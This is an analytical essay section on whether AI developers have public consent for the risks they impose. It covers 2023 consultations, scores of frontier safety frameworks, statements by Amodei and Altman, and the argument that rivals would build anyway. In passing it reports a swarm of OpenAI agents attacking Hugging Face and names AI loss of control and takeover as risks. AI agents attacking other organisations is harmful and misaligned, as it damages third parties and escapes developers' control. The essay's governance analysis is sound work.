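### Two consultations in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise involving OpenAI. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans who matched the national population in age, gender, income and region chose between pairs of statements completing the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". They could also add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the five ranked highest, and the organisers wrote the rest. People most wanted the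 public to understand AI systems fully, because they worried about relying too much on something they didn't understand. Their second priority was sufficient regulation.

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk, and the fear that rules would be overbearing ranked last. "Advanced AI", which included the danger of AI systems taking over, came sixth. Like the polls of autumn 2026, a ranking doesn't show how much risk people would accept.

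The organisers also removed statements they thought they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". They wanted to find out which risks developers should test for, and they could not base a test on a demand to stop altogether. They kept a statement at the other extreme, which called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild", and it came last of the 136. Because participants could not vote for the most restrictive view, the exercise cannot show how many of them objected to OpenAI going ahead at all.

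OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a roundtable with six participants, considering the findings and responding to them, and it did all three. The recruiters had told people that the process would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories, but OpenAI had not promised that any decision would depend on the result.

In its response, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. The rest of the response mostly described work already under way, such as a network of outsiders who look for faults in its models and grants to ten teams for experiments in democratic input. It ended with a general commitment to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. The response didn't name any release OpenAI would delay or policy it would change. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended tying public input to actual decisions.

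Anthropic worked with the same organisation on Collective Constitutional AI, also in 2023, in which members of the public helped to choose principles for a language model to follow. This gave them a say over the model's values, but not over how much danger its developer may impose. A person could help to write a rule requiring a model to be honest and still think that the company should not release it. Neither company asked participants whether it should release its models, so neither could cite its exercise as public approval of its releases.

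### The published safety frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

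All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the highest risk a company will accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Most companies therefore do badly on the first question, which makes the second hard to answer well. In the invented case, people can see that the developer's limit of 0.5% is fifty times their own, but someone who reads that a company will not accept a "severe" risk can't tell whether she disagrees with it.

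A company that states no limit still has one in practice, because it stops adding safeguards at some point. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders have trouble examining an unstated limit or noticing when the company loosens it. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who makes the final decision.

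The scores depend on the assessors' judgement and measure what companies promise in the documents, not what they do. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the assessment, so a different team might have chosen different ones. Low scores are also natural in a young field. But the public has to rely on the documents because it can't watch companies make decisions.

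California has given these promises some legal force through SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A company is less likely to violate a vague framework than a precise one, so the law may reward vagueness. It also holds each company to the standard it chose, whether or not the public would have accepted it.

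### Amodei on public concern

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the popular industry view that AI has a public relations problem. He wrote that people worry about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real", and called their concern "democratic accountability working as it should".

A developer can say that people are right about the risks without treating their concern as evidence. Amodei already believed the risks were real, so the public's agreement gave him little reason to revise his estimate.

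His remark about accountability goes further, because it suggests that the public has some authority over companies like his. But he expects the public to exercise it through government. He proposes that independent assessors test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal sets no threshold for unacceptable risk. A legislature could ask the public how much risk is acceptable and write the answer into law. Until it does, a majority that accepts the assessors' estimate but still objects to a release has no way to stop it.

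Amodei also gave instrumental reasons for taking public concern seriously. He thought the backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act, and he wanted to direct it towards constructive solutions before it turned into "formless anger and violence".

Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. Soha's *Cha đẻ ChatGPT vừa giải thích tại sao mọi người lại ghét*, a Vietnamese news report, attributes the opposition to electricity bills, water and noise as well as to fears about jobs, and says that about 40 local measures in the United States now restrict data centres. Amodei may be partly right, but some of the opposition has a simpler explanation, which is that a data centre is one of the few parts of AI development that a town can refuse.

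In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities. He said two things had convinced him: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He did not list public disagreement, but he added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would give people more time to deliberate. Having a say in how a technology is used is narrower than having a say in whether a company should build it. In that passage, he also presents deliberation as an added benefit of a slowdown that he defends on safety grounds.

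In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the AI industry setting its own pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's reply to the general worry is that laws take time, so companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

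Karpf's objection has little force against the slowdown itself, because a company doesn't need anyone's permission to be more careful. But a company that chooses how much to slow down also chooses how much danger remains, and the people exposed to that danger still have the same complaint.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made several statements that are hard to reconcile. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that the most important decisions about AI could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco and belonged to democratic processes and governments accountable to citizens. He also said that the industry should not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too great to justify slowing down, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*.

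In October, when Politico asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reports that he linked this to his support for lighter regulation. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Adam Carlson, who runs a polling firm, complained that Altman had not said which bad things he meant.

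Carlson's complaint concerns the first of the four questions. "Some bad things" could mean more fraud or a deadly epidemic, and people who would accept one might refuse the other. Altman was at least open about the trade-off, and any widely used technology does some harm. He also said he wanted to put AI into people's hands, but using a product doesn't mean accepting a danger to everyone.

At a conference in November, Altman came closer to treating disagreement as a reason in itself. According to Soha, he imagined the industry offering people a cure for cancer and cheaper goods if they gave up control over their lives and any say in their future. He said he would refuse that bargain too, and that people's fear was reasonable. His objection would hold even if the cure worked and no catastrophe followed. But Altman was discussing what was wrong with the industry's pitch, so OpenAI could respond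 either by giving people a way to refuse or just by describing its plans more attractively.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, presented public concern as a demand for reassurance. "People want to know AI is being developed safely", she said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), adding that this starts with what companies do themselves. That would satisfy someone who only doubts a company's competence, but it doesn't answer the majorities who told pollsters they wanted slower development or a larger role for government. Experts and analysts in the same article suggested that the companies' warnings might help them gain political influence and attract investors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, though a company can sincerely hold a position and also profit from it.

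Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Amodei's plan the right path, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. His remark supports pacing but doesn't indicate what he thinks a developer owes people who object to its releases.

Companies have come closer to a good answer on the third question when security experts object. In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee how they would respond to a warning from the country's intelligence agencies or its AI Security Institute. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI would investigate immediately and could halt training or deployment, and that Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

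These commitments require the companies to respond to evidence about risk. They would not require either company to stop if an agency and the public agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% but the public thought that too high to accept. The representatives also warned that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. This makes it more important to hear objections before a release, because the developer may be unable to act on them later.

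### Changes announced in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI announced further steps. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Altman wrote that AI's intelligence relative to people should be limited so that people stay in control of the future. He thought the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

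Anthropic's six-week delay is a real change in the direction that many people wanted, but it was not a response to their disagreement. Amodei said it was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone stealing the model would need. Those reasons would have supported the same delay whether the public was content or strongly opposed. Altman's proposal also ties the limits to safety and human abilities, not to how much risk people will accept.

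Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have the same access as employees and check whether a company follows its stated practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitment but wrote that AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Even with full access, evaluators could correct a company's risk estimate but would have no authority to accept the risk on other people's behalf.

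In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would prevent a developer from choosing the participants or removing the most awkward answers, but it would also leave the assembly without the power to enforce its decisions. A developer could partly solve that problem, and answer the third question very well, by promising before the assembly met to follow its verdict on a particular release.

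### The argument that others would go ahead anyway

A developer that continues despite objections may argue that stopping would protect no one, because someone less careful would build the same thing. Amodei wrote in September that deciding not to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave its development to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again cited the danger from authoritarian states as one reason a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said he helped found Anthropic because a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

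The argument can be sound. Suppose that if the developer in the invented case waits, there is a 90% chance that a rival will release a similar system with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. The risk from waiting is then 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.27%. If the developer's own release would replace the rival's, the risk is only 0.1%, so people are safer if it goes ahead. With these risks, releasing is safer whenever the chance that the rival would otherwise release its system is more than one in three.

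But the result depends on the developer's release replacing the rival's. If the rival is just as likely to release its system either way, the developer's release raises the total risk from 0.27% to about 0.37%. If competition also makes the rival hurry, so that its system carries a 0.5% risk, the total is about 0.55%. Amodei thinks Anthropic can improve other companies' practices most effectively when it leads, but he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the field. To use the argument honestly, a developer must estimate both effects, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

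Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused the companies of making the race worse and said that both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. If he is right, each company is part of the reason the other thinks it can't stop, and so partly causes the rivalry it sees as unavoidable.

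His resignation is limited evidence about how the companies behave. He saw them from inside, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, but employees who are satisfied with a company's safety work have no reason to resign in protest. Anthropic had recently said it was taking action to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

The resignation also shows that the argument overlooks how a public departure can influence other people. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with his concerns, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. A researcher who reasons that quitting will change nothing, because the company will hire somebody else, may miss such effects. Similarly, a leading company that stopped and explained why might persuade a legislature to act or make it harder for its rivals to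 continue. It might also be ignored while its rivals took its customers, but a developer can't assume this would happen just because the assumption is more convenient.

Another way to test the argument is to ask what the developer would do if everyone else stopped. If the behaviour of others is its only reason to continue, it should want a pause that includes them all. thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on those terms, and suspects that he would not. Amodei gives two further reasons against a pause that do not depend on rivals: AI's benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but that makes Anthropic the judge of when to stop. A developer that would continue for the benefits alone is relying on its own view of what risk is worth taking, which is what the objectors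 dispute.

### What the argument leaves of the objectors' claim

Even when the argument works, it is about effects. It can defeat an instrumental case for waiting by showing that people would face more danger if the developer waited, but it doesn't show that they have accepted the danger. In the example, the public's limit is 0.01%. The risk from the developer's release is 10 times that limit and the expected risk from the rival is 27 times that limit, so going ahead is at best the less bad of two options that people have refused.

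Suppose a bus is about to cross a dangerous mountain pass against its passengers' wishes. A drunk man will drive it unless a tired woman takes the wheel first. If nobody can stop the bus, she does the passengers a service by driving. But they still have a complaint about being on that road, so she must drive as safely as she can and help anyone who is trying to stop the bus. She must also stop if the drunk man gives up, even if she has profitable business on the other side.

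Someone can therefore join an AI developer to work on safety while believing that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. They may think that the benefits of the most advanced systems don't yet justify the danger, and that only the prospect of less careful rivals excuses building them. This position is consistent, because one company's withdrawal might make matters worse even though a halt by all of them would help. But it commits the person to supporting enforceable limits on every developer, including their own employer, and to leaving if the work adds more danger than it prevents. Money and loyalty make it hard to judge when that has happened.

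The same commitments apply to the company. It should tell the public that it is acting against their wishes because of its rivals, publish its reasons for thinking that its participation lowers the risk, and help create rules that would also bind its rivals. If such rules eventually held back every other developer, the company in the invented case could no longer justify its 0.1% risk by comparing it with the 0.27% that others would impose. The alternative would then be zero risk, so the company would have to justify the whole 0.1% to people who would accept no more than 0.01%.
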